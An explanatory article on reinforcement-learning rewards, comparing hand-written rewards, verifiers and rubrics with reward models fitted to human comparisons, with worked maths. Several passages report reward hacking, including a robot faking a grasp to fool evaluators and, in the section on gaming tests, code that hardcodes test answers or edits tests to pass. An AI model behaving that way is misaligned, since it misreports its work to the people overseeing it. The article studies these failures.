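# Hand-written reward functions and reward models learned from comparisons: what a single score can and cannot represent

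## What a reward does in training and where it comes from

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts and receives a number, called the reward, for what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games and simulated robots and later applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model give good answers rather than merely likely ones, and the reward determines which answers count as good. The reward can come from a rule that people write or from a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would choose.

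### The basic terms

When someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?", that question is the prompt and the complete answer is the response. The model produces the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. One policy might often answer "Yes, that's fine". Another might usually warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, alongside some of those tablets, strain the kidneys, and then ask which tablet the person takes. Reinforcement learning moves a model from the first kind of policy toward the second if the second kind of answer receives a higher reward.

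In older uses of reinforcement learning, a system collects many rewards in a row. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. Switching the heater on or off changes the temperature at the next step, so training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, often with later rewards counted for less. The set-up for language models is usually simpler. The prompt comes from a fixed collection, the answer does not affect which prompt comes next, and the model receives one reward for the complete response, so the return equals the reward.

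### Two sources of reward

With a hand-written reward function, people state the criterion themselves. For the medical model, they might take exam questions with known answers and write a program that gives one point for the right option and none for a wrong one. They might also list the points that a good answer on ibuprofen should contain and give each a weight. The thermostat's two-degree rule is also a hand-written reward.

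A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers, not on a written criterion. A doctor or a paid labeller reads two answers to the ibuprofen question and picks the better one, without having to say why. Developers collect thousands of such choices on many prompts and train a separate model to predict them. That model's output serves as the reward. Lambert contrasts this reward, which developers learn from people and can change, with the reward in classic reinforcement learning, which is a fixed part of the environment.

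Researchers learn rewards from human judgements because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A hand-written reward for either would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted (reward hacking). Demonstrations can sometimes replace the formula, but a person cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a body that has many joints and is shaped nothing like a human's. People also cannot score everything the system does, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a small number of human judgements and trained a model to predict the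 rest.

Their best-known demonstration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves by hopping. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was closer to a backflip, that the two were equally good, or that they could not be compared. Meanwhile, the policy practised against the current reward predictor, and the program sent pairs of clips from that practice to the person and updated the predictor on the accumulated answers. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the policy had gone through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time.

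The announcement also includes a reward that the researchers wrote by hand for comparison. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by one plus small bonuses for height, effort at the joints and backward movement. It took two hours to write and produced a backflip, but one that the researchers described as much less elegant. The comparison shows only that judging was quicker than specifying in this case and gave a better-looking result, not that the backflip was impossible to specify. The researchers also did the judging themselves.

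Harder evidence comes from tasks where Christiano and colleagues had a true reward and hid it from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, although each result with human feedback rests on a single run. On one task, human feedback worked better than feedback from an artificial judge that followed the true reward exactly, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which was a useful hint. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games. With 5,500 comparisons the system learned a good deal on most of them, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

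In the same work, people compare rather than grade because consistent comparisons were much easier to obtain than consistent absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difficulty in getting consistent scores for text, and in its synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

A learned reward reflects the limits of the people whose judgments it is trained on. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. When comparing medical answers, evaluators could likewise prefer one that sounds confident but is wrong.

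### Training from human feedback, step by step

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to pretrained language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave it the form that most later accounts describe. The paper's model, InstructGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already replied to questions in a sensible form. A copy of it stays frozen for the rest of training and serves as the reference policy.

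Next, the model receives a prompt, such as the ibuprofen question, and samples two or more responses to it. The responses differ because the model draws tokens at random according to the tokens' probabilities.

In the simplest arrangement, a labeller then sees two responses and marks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four at a time and asked for the best, so that each reading of the prompt covered more responses. Ouyang and colleagues had a team of 40 contractors rank several. Such choices are noisy even among careful people. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

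The developers fit the reward model to these choices. They usually start from a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. The new model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them predicts, through the Bradley–Terry formula, how likely people are to prefer one response to the other. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step.

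The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy answers new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer without human review. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them. This is useful because a reward model is reliable on behaviour similar to what people judged, and training steadily moves the policy away from that behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and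 it repeated the same volley endlessly.

The recipe worked well by its own standard, human preference. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

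Many current models train on both hand-written and learned rewards. Lambert describes how DeepSeek-R1, a model built for mathematical and logical reasoning, was trained with lengthy reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A later stage combined such checks with reward models fitted to preferences.

### The objective and its solution

The last step has a compact mathematical statement, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in essentially this form:

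$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is a response, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The policy in training, $\pi$, gives response $y$ the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ after prompt $x$. Training starts from the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and it is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. The developers choose the number $\beta$, which sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Training looks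 for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty, which is also averaged over prompts.

The penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto one high-scoring answer. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only whether a continuation of a story was positive and happy, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Those standards came from the reference policy, so the judges did not have to express them.

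For a given reward and a given $\beta$ the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula divides each response's reward by $\beta$, takes the exponential, and multiplies it by the probability that the reference policy gave to that response. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt $x$, makes the results add up to one.

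*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version of the short proof. With the KL term written out, the objective for one prompt is the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ under the policy. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^{*}$ gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the unique best policy.

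To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that only three responses to the ibuprofen question were possible, with the rewards in the table, and that $\beta$ were 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of the interaction and asks which tablet | 0.20 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| "Ask your doctor", and nothing more | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.29 |
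| "Yes, that's fine" | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The careful answer goes from least likely to most likely, but the careless one keeps almost a fifth of the probability because the reference policy favoured it. Adding 5 to all three rewards would leave these probabilities unchanged, since every product and their sum would grow by the same factor. A response that had zero probability under the reference policy would stay at zero whatever its reward. Korbak and colleagues, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), interpret the formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

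Developers cannot compute this policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid the sum and train the policy on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. PPO only approaches the optimum, so the formula is best read as the target of training. Ziegler and colleagues tested a small model with a known reward and found a significant gap from the optimum after two million practice responses, though longer training largely closed it.

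The formula does not depend on where $r$ came from. An exam answer key and a reward model fitted to doctors' choices both enter it as one number for each response. The doctors' views on accuracy, caution or tone can affect training only through that number, which raises the question of which judgements a single score can represent and which it loses. Another question is whether to score the whole answer at once or each step or token separately. A third is what kind of policy a given reward produces, since the exponential turns differences in score into differences in probability.

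## Hand-written rewards, from game scores to automatic checks and rubrics

A hand-written reward function starts from a criterion people can state and a procedure for checking it. The procedure may be a game's scoring rule, a formula over a robot's sensor readings, a program that compares an answer with an answer key, or a list of weighted points that a grader works through. Like a learned reward, the function outputs one number, but anyone with the specification can work out how that number was calculated.

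### What an explicit criterion does well

The medical exam gives one point for the right option and none for a wrong one. A pharmacist who finds a mistake in the answer key can correct that entry without changing the rest. A reward of zero means the policy picked a wrong option, and an average reward of 0.6 means it got 60% of the questions right. The position of zero doesn't matter for training, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but developers need it to tell whether the policy has become any good, and a score fitted to comparisons has no such zero. The exam rule also stays the same on every question, however far the policy's answers drift from anything the rule's writers had in mind.

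An outsider can audit a reward only if its designers publish it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that train driving policies by reinforcement learning and tried to reconstruct ten of them in full. This required the reward function, the discount factor (the rate at which later rewards count for less), the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers described all of these thoroughly, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

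A reward rule also keeps its meaning in new situations only if its measurements still work there. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote a reward that depends on a program for recognising types of terrain. When the robot reaches lava, which is new to the program, the program returns a meaningless classification. The reward for crossing lava is therefore arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it.

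The main limit of explicit specification is that it requires a criterion that can be stated and checked. This is hard for driving, where Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger comfort and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to quantify each of these and decide how to weigh them against each other, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians may well choose different weights. Official statistics don't provide those weights either. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel per disengagement, which occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. That figure covers only progress and failure, and a cautious safety driver can make it look worse while preventing collisions.

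### Points for progress

When the real goal is hard to specify, designers often reward something easier to specify that usually accompanies it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

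The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared a short while after it knocked them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it came back. It also caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

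The boat did very well by the only standard it had, the score. The score works for people because they already want to win the race, so the points don't have to supply that goal. Knox and colleagues object to calling such behaviour "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", because these terms put the blame on the agent when it has correctly optimised a flawed measure. OpenAI's researchers guessed that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, and added that a reward extrapolated from other games could be faulty too.

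In an older and simpler case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they first rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

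### Potential shaping

The bonus for heading towards the goal is an example of reward shaping, in which designers add guidance to the reward for the actual task. This helps because a bicycle that wobbles at random may never reach a distant goal, and if only reaching the goal is rewarded, the learner gets no hint of what to do differently. But the added rewards can change which behaviour scores best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards can be added without changing the best behaviour.

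Their method gives every state (every situation the agent can be in) a number called its potential, and pays for changes in potential. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the potential of state $s$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, which is 1 when later rewards count in full. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

According to the theorem, shaping of this form does not change which policies are best, whatever potential is chosen.

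Klassen illustrates the point with a small problem that has no discounting. A bicycle can move forwards and backwards along a row of four positions, A, B, C and D. Each move between these positions loses one point, and the final move from D to the goal earns 100. A designer could add 3 points for every forward move and nothing for a backward one. Alternatively, the designer could assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal, then add the change in potential to the reward for each move.

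| Moves | Original reward | 3 extra points for each forward move | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B back to A | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Round trip from A to B and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight from A to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

Both kinds of shaping add 9 points for riding straight to the goal. With the plain bonus, however, each round trip between A and B also earns a point. A bicycle that makes fifty round trips before setting off ends with 156 points instead of 106, and more round trips would always raise its score further. With potentials, the 3 points gained on the way to B are lost on the way back, so each round trip loses 2 points, just as it did before shaping.

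The same cancellation happens on any route. Adding up the shaping rewards over a run that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the end state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount depends on where the run started, and nothing the agent does afterwards can alter it. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and leaves their order alone. As Klassen notes, this protects nearly best policies too, which matters because training seldom finds the very best one.

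Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies unless the designer knows more about how the task works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result to all changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

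A useful potential estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from its current state. Klassen's slides describe a test on a grid where the agent loses a point per step and a move succeeds four times out of five, so the agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step. The experimenters set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the estimate were perfect, the best attainable future reward after shaping would be zero from every square, and the agent could learn from the next step alone.

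According to DeepMind (2020), the points for targets in the boat race acted as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. Shaping based on a potential for progress along the course would give no net reward for a closed circle in the lagoon. The state would have to include the number of laps completed, because a lap of a circular track also returns the boat to the same place. The shaping would also have to be added to a true reward for finishing. The theorem guarantees only that shaping does no harm to the task as written, so it doesn't help if that task is the wrong one.

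### How designers go wrong

Knox and colleagues found that researchers seldom use the safe form of shaping. Of their 19 driving papers, 13 clearly included shaping, such as rewards for keeping near the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes. These are rules of thumb for good driving, and each has obvious exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The reviewers studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

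The reviewers then applied a test that can be done by hand. It compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the published reward functions, and seven of them gave the car that crashed the higher total.

A made-up reward shows how easily this happens. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 20 for a collision. On a ten-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 minus 20, or 30 points, while a parked car scores zero. Raising the penalty to 60 gives the parked car the higher score, but the reward still favours reckless driving over staying parked. A car that crashes every six kilometres scores the same as a parked one, and a car that crashes every seven kilometres scores higher. The penalty would have to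 be 5 million points to move the break-even point to one crash every 500,000 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine published rewards and compared it with rough estimates of how often people crash. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would score higher by driving than by parking. One of the papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.

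One argument for lenient penalties is that, under a realistic penalty, a learner that drives badly would learn not to drive at all and so never improve. To address this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty to its true value as the policy improves. Designers should label a lenient penalty as a training aid, whereas the papers used it as the definition of good driving.

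All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the trained policy looked satisfactory. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed this process by giving 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour each to tune a reward for a small puzzle. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry.

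Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function was four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. A correct reward followed directly from the goal, with one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards, and 53% ended with a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

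Booth and colleagues traced many of the failures to participants ranking the four conditions from worst to best and giving each a number to match. One participant set hungry and thirsty to −1, thirsty only to −0.35, hungry only to 0.3 and neither to 1. The agent collects a reward at every step, so the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink for the whole run, even though the ranking seems reasonable. Being hungry but not thirsty earns the agent 0.3 per step, and walking to the food risks the penalties for thirst. Of the participants, 83% reasoned about how good single states were, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

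The participants worked under time pressure on a toy problem, and a team with months to spare might catch such errors, but real tasks need far more than four numbers. The study also found that tuning by trial and error fits a reward to the algorithm used. The researchers tested 5,196 reward functions for the same puzzle under different settings of one learning algorithm, and a reward's rank under one setting had little or no correlation with its rank under another. A published reward function can therefore be easy to read and still owe its success to training details that readers would not think to look for.

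### Verifiers for language models

For language models, the natural counterpart of a game score is a verifier, a program that checks a response. Verifiers suit mathematics and programming because a math problem can have a definite answer, and a computer can run code to see whether it works.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known reward of this kind, used to train R1-Zero, the first version of the model. The reward is the sum of two rule-based parts, weighted equally. An accuracy reward checks whether the response is correct. In mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the known solution. A format reward checks the layout, in particular whether the model encloses its reasoning between designated tags.

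If correctness and the required layout are each worth one point, an answer in that layout earns 2 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The accuracy rule checks only the final answer, so a sound proof and a lucky guess receive the same reward if they end in the same number. Scoring the reasoning steps is a different design with its own difficulties.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, uses these points to compare responses to the same problem. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its central formula. The policy writes several responses, the program scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and only accuracy counts. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response receives about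 +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. If there is also a format reward, the policy can still learn from a group of wrong answers to lay its answers out properly, though it learns nothing about mathematics from them.

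The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether the models scored whole responses or individual steps, because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, the finished model's first stage of reinforcement learning also used only rules, for accuracy, format and consistent use of one language. The later stage used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which the survey describes as feasible at that point only because the earlier stages had already made the reasoning solid.

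DeepSeek's remark about reward hacking is based on experience rather than a controlled comparison. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) makes such a comparison for mathematics, between rule-based verifiers and language models that judge whether an answer matches the reference. A rule can reject a correct answer because it is written in an unexpected form, such as "one half" where the key has 0.5, while a language model can recognise that the two are equal. On a fixed collection of answers, the model-based verifiers were significantly more accurate.

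The advantage did not hold up in training. The model-based verifiers marked some wrong responses as correct when they contained certain patterns, particularly after the verifiers had been fine-tuned for the job. The policy learned to exploit those patterns, and its rewards rose without a matching rise in correct answers. A test on a fixed collection measures how often a verifier errs on ordinary answers, but reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward whatever answers the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. An error that is rare on the fixed collection can therefore become common by the end of training.

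Rule-based verifiers have shortcomings too, and *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, another version of the same paper, reports that these harm training more as the policy gets stronger. One possible reason is that correct answers make up a larger share of those scored zero. Suppose a program wrongly rejects a tenth of all correct answers. If the policy solves 30 of 100 problems, 73 responses receive zero, and 3 of them are correct. If it solves 90, 19 responses receive zero, and 9 of them, nearly half, are correct.

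### When the policy games the tests

In programming, the usual verifier is a set of tests. Feng and colleagues use the simplest version, which gives a reward of 1 if the code runs and passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests try it on three lists. A function that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers passes every test but cannot sort any other list. If the policy can also edit files on the machine where the tests run, it may be able to change the tests so that its code passes. Both methods earn a reward of 1, because the reward depends only on whether the code runs and passes.

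Developers can make such shortcuts harder by adding tests, hiding the tests from the policy and blocking its access to the checking program. These measures improve the specification but leave it incomplete, because a program that "sorts any list" must work on infinitely many lists and the tests check only a few of them.

The same problem affects any published score computed by a program. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks, and people who read its solutions find that 20 of the passes relied on an exploit. The model scores 80% if the exploits count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 75% (60 out of 80) if the evaluators discard those tasks. All three figures describe the same behaviour, and the tests cannot determine which to report. Somebody has to decide what an exploit is and then look for it, which brings back the human judgement that the automatic check was meant to replace.

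### Rubrics and judge models

No program can check whether an answer about ibuprofen is careful and complete, but developers can write down what a good answer contains. A rubric lists these criteria and gives each a weight. A judge, usually another language model, marks which criteria the response meets. The reward is the sum of the weights of those criteria, often divided by the highest possible total so that a perfect answer scores 1.

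A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this, shown with two answers. One answer warns of the interaction and asks which tablet the person takes, and the other says only "Ask your doctor".

| Criterion | Weight | Careful answer | "Ask your doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | met | not met |
| Says that with some tablets it can strain the kidneys | 3 | met | not met |
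| Asks which tablet the person takes | 2 | met | not met |
| Refers the person to a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | not met | met |
| Tells the person to stop the prescribed tablets | −5 | not met | not met |
| Total out of 10 | | 8 | 2 |

People write the rubric's criteria, weights and the rule for adding up the points, so a doctor who thinks the question about the tablet deserves more than 2 points can change its weight. The judge assigns the marks, and it learned from data how to decide whether a text "says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure". A reward model trained on comparisons also learns the criteria and their weights, and nobody can look them up.

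A policy in training can exploit a rubric in two ways. One is through what the written criteria leave out. A response could meet all four positive criteria, recommend twice the safe dose, and still score 10 out of 10 because no line mentions the dose. Similarly, Knox and colleagues point out that a driving reward that omits passenger comfort is unaffected by it, even if the designers care about comfort. Adding lines helps, but the list of things a medical answer should not contain is open-ended.

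The other weakness is the judge, which might accept a vague mention of "possible side effects" as a warning about the kidneys. Training would then favour vague mentions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found this sort of error in judges that only had to decide whether two mathematical answers agreed. Deciding whether a paragraph meets a criterion in ordinary language leaves more room for interpretation, so there is little reason to expect a rubric's judge to be more reliable, although the study did not test one. Scoring each criterion separately at least limits the damage, because a response wrongly judged to meet one criterion gains only that criterion's weight.

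Feng and colleagues compared a language-model judge with other rewards in training. The judge, GPT-5, gave each response a single overall score rather than marking it line by line, so the experiment is evidence about the learned half of a rubric reward, not about the value of written criteria. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. One version of each model learned from the judge's scores. Another learned from SkyLlama, a reward model fitted to preferences. A third learned from rewards that people had chosen for each task: answer checks for mathematics, tests for programming, an equal mix of a word-overlap formula and a learned score for translation, and SkyLlama for conversation.

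The results in mathematics depend heavily on the model being trained. The figures are percentages of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder Hendrycks-Math.

| Reward in training | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen | Hendrycks-Math, Llama | Hendrycks-Math, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 60.5 | 32.0 | 49.8 | 19.8 |
| Chosen by people for each task | 42.4 | 95.3 | 40.0 | 53.8 |
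| SkyLlama | 11.3 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 72.0 | 92.0 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

On the school-level problems, the judge did far better than the reward model with both policies. Exact answer checks did best for Qwen, but Llama scored lower after the same training than before it. Exact checks on the mathematics evidently did not guarantee progress when the same policy was also learning three other kinds of task from other rewards. Qwen scored exactly zero after training on SkyLlama, which is odd because it improved on the harder set. The policy may have stopped giving its answers in the format that the GSM8K check requires, in which case the zero would reflect formatting more than arithmetic.

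For conversation, training on the judge raised Qwen's score from 71.7 to 78.3 and Llama's from 69.0 to 71.3, while training on SkyLlama lowered both. The conversation test favours the judge, because GPT-5 also marked it. Because language-model judges tend to favour long responses, Feng and colleagues also tracked length. The policies trained on the judge wrote responses more than 30% longer than before, whereas those trained on SkyLlama wrote slightly or considerably shorter ones. Longer answers may be better, but Feng and colleagues conclude that even the GPT-5 judge left loopholes for format and verbosity.

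Their own proposal makes written and learned rewards harder to tell apart. For each prompt, a language model decides whether any reward in a growing library suits the task. If none does, it either fetches a specialised reward model from the internet or writes a new checking program in Python. The new program joins the library once an automatic review confirms that it runs. Averaged over all the tests, Llama scored 41.7 with this system, compared with 39.9 for the judge and 33.6 for the rewards that people had chosen. Such a program is as explicit as any answer key, and a person can read and correct it. But no person has stated its criterion, and unless someone reads the program, the designers know no more about what they are rewarding than they would with a learned score.

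## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons and what its score means

A learned score gets its meaning from the procedure that produces it, because no written criterion defines it. That procedure is based on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons, such as matches between sports teams.

### The formula, the model and the loss

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength. The chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

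$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two responses' scores into the probability $p$ that the first response wins. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Conversely, the gap is the log odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.

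Lambert describes the usual way to build the model that produces these scores. A language model processes the prompt followed by the response, and at each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Because the model processes text from left to right, only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole response. A small added layer multiplies each number in that last hidden state by a weight and sums the products to get the score. The model scores each response in a comparison separately.

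Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts badly. For a comparison in which the labeller chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response is 3 ahead and 3.05 when it is 3 behind. Each comparison pushes the gap towards the labeller's choice, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice, so confident mistakes bring the largest corrections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies the procedure as logistic regression (the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) on differences in score.

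### Reading the size of a gap

Suppose 100 labellers compare two answers to the ibuprofen question. A warns of the interaction and asks which tablet the person takes, while B says only "Ask your doctor". If 73 labellers choose A, training settles with A's score about 1 higher than B's. At that point, each of the 73 choices for A contributes 0.27 to the gradient towards widening the gap, and each of the 27 choices for B contributes 0.73 towards narrowing it. Both totals are 19.7, so they cancel.

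Now suppose B also wins 73% of its comparisons with C, "Yes, that's fine". B then scores 1 point higher than C, and A scores 2 points higher than C, which gives the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier table. The model must therefore predict that A beats C 88% of the time, even if no labeller compared them. This prediction follows from giving each answer a single score, and it can be wrong.

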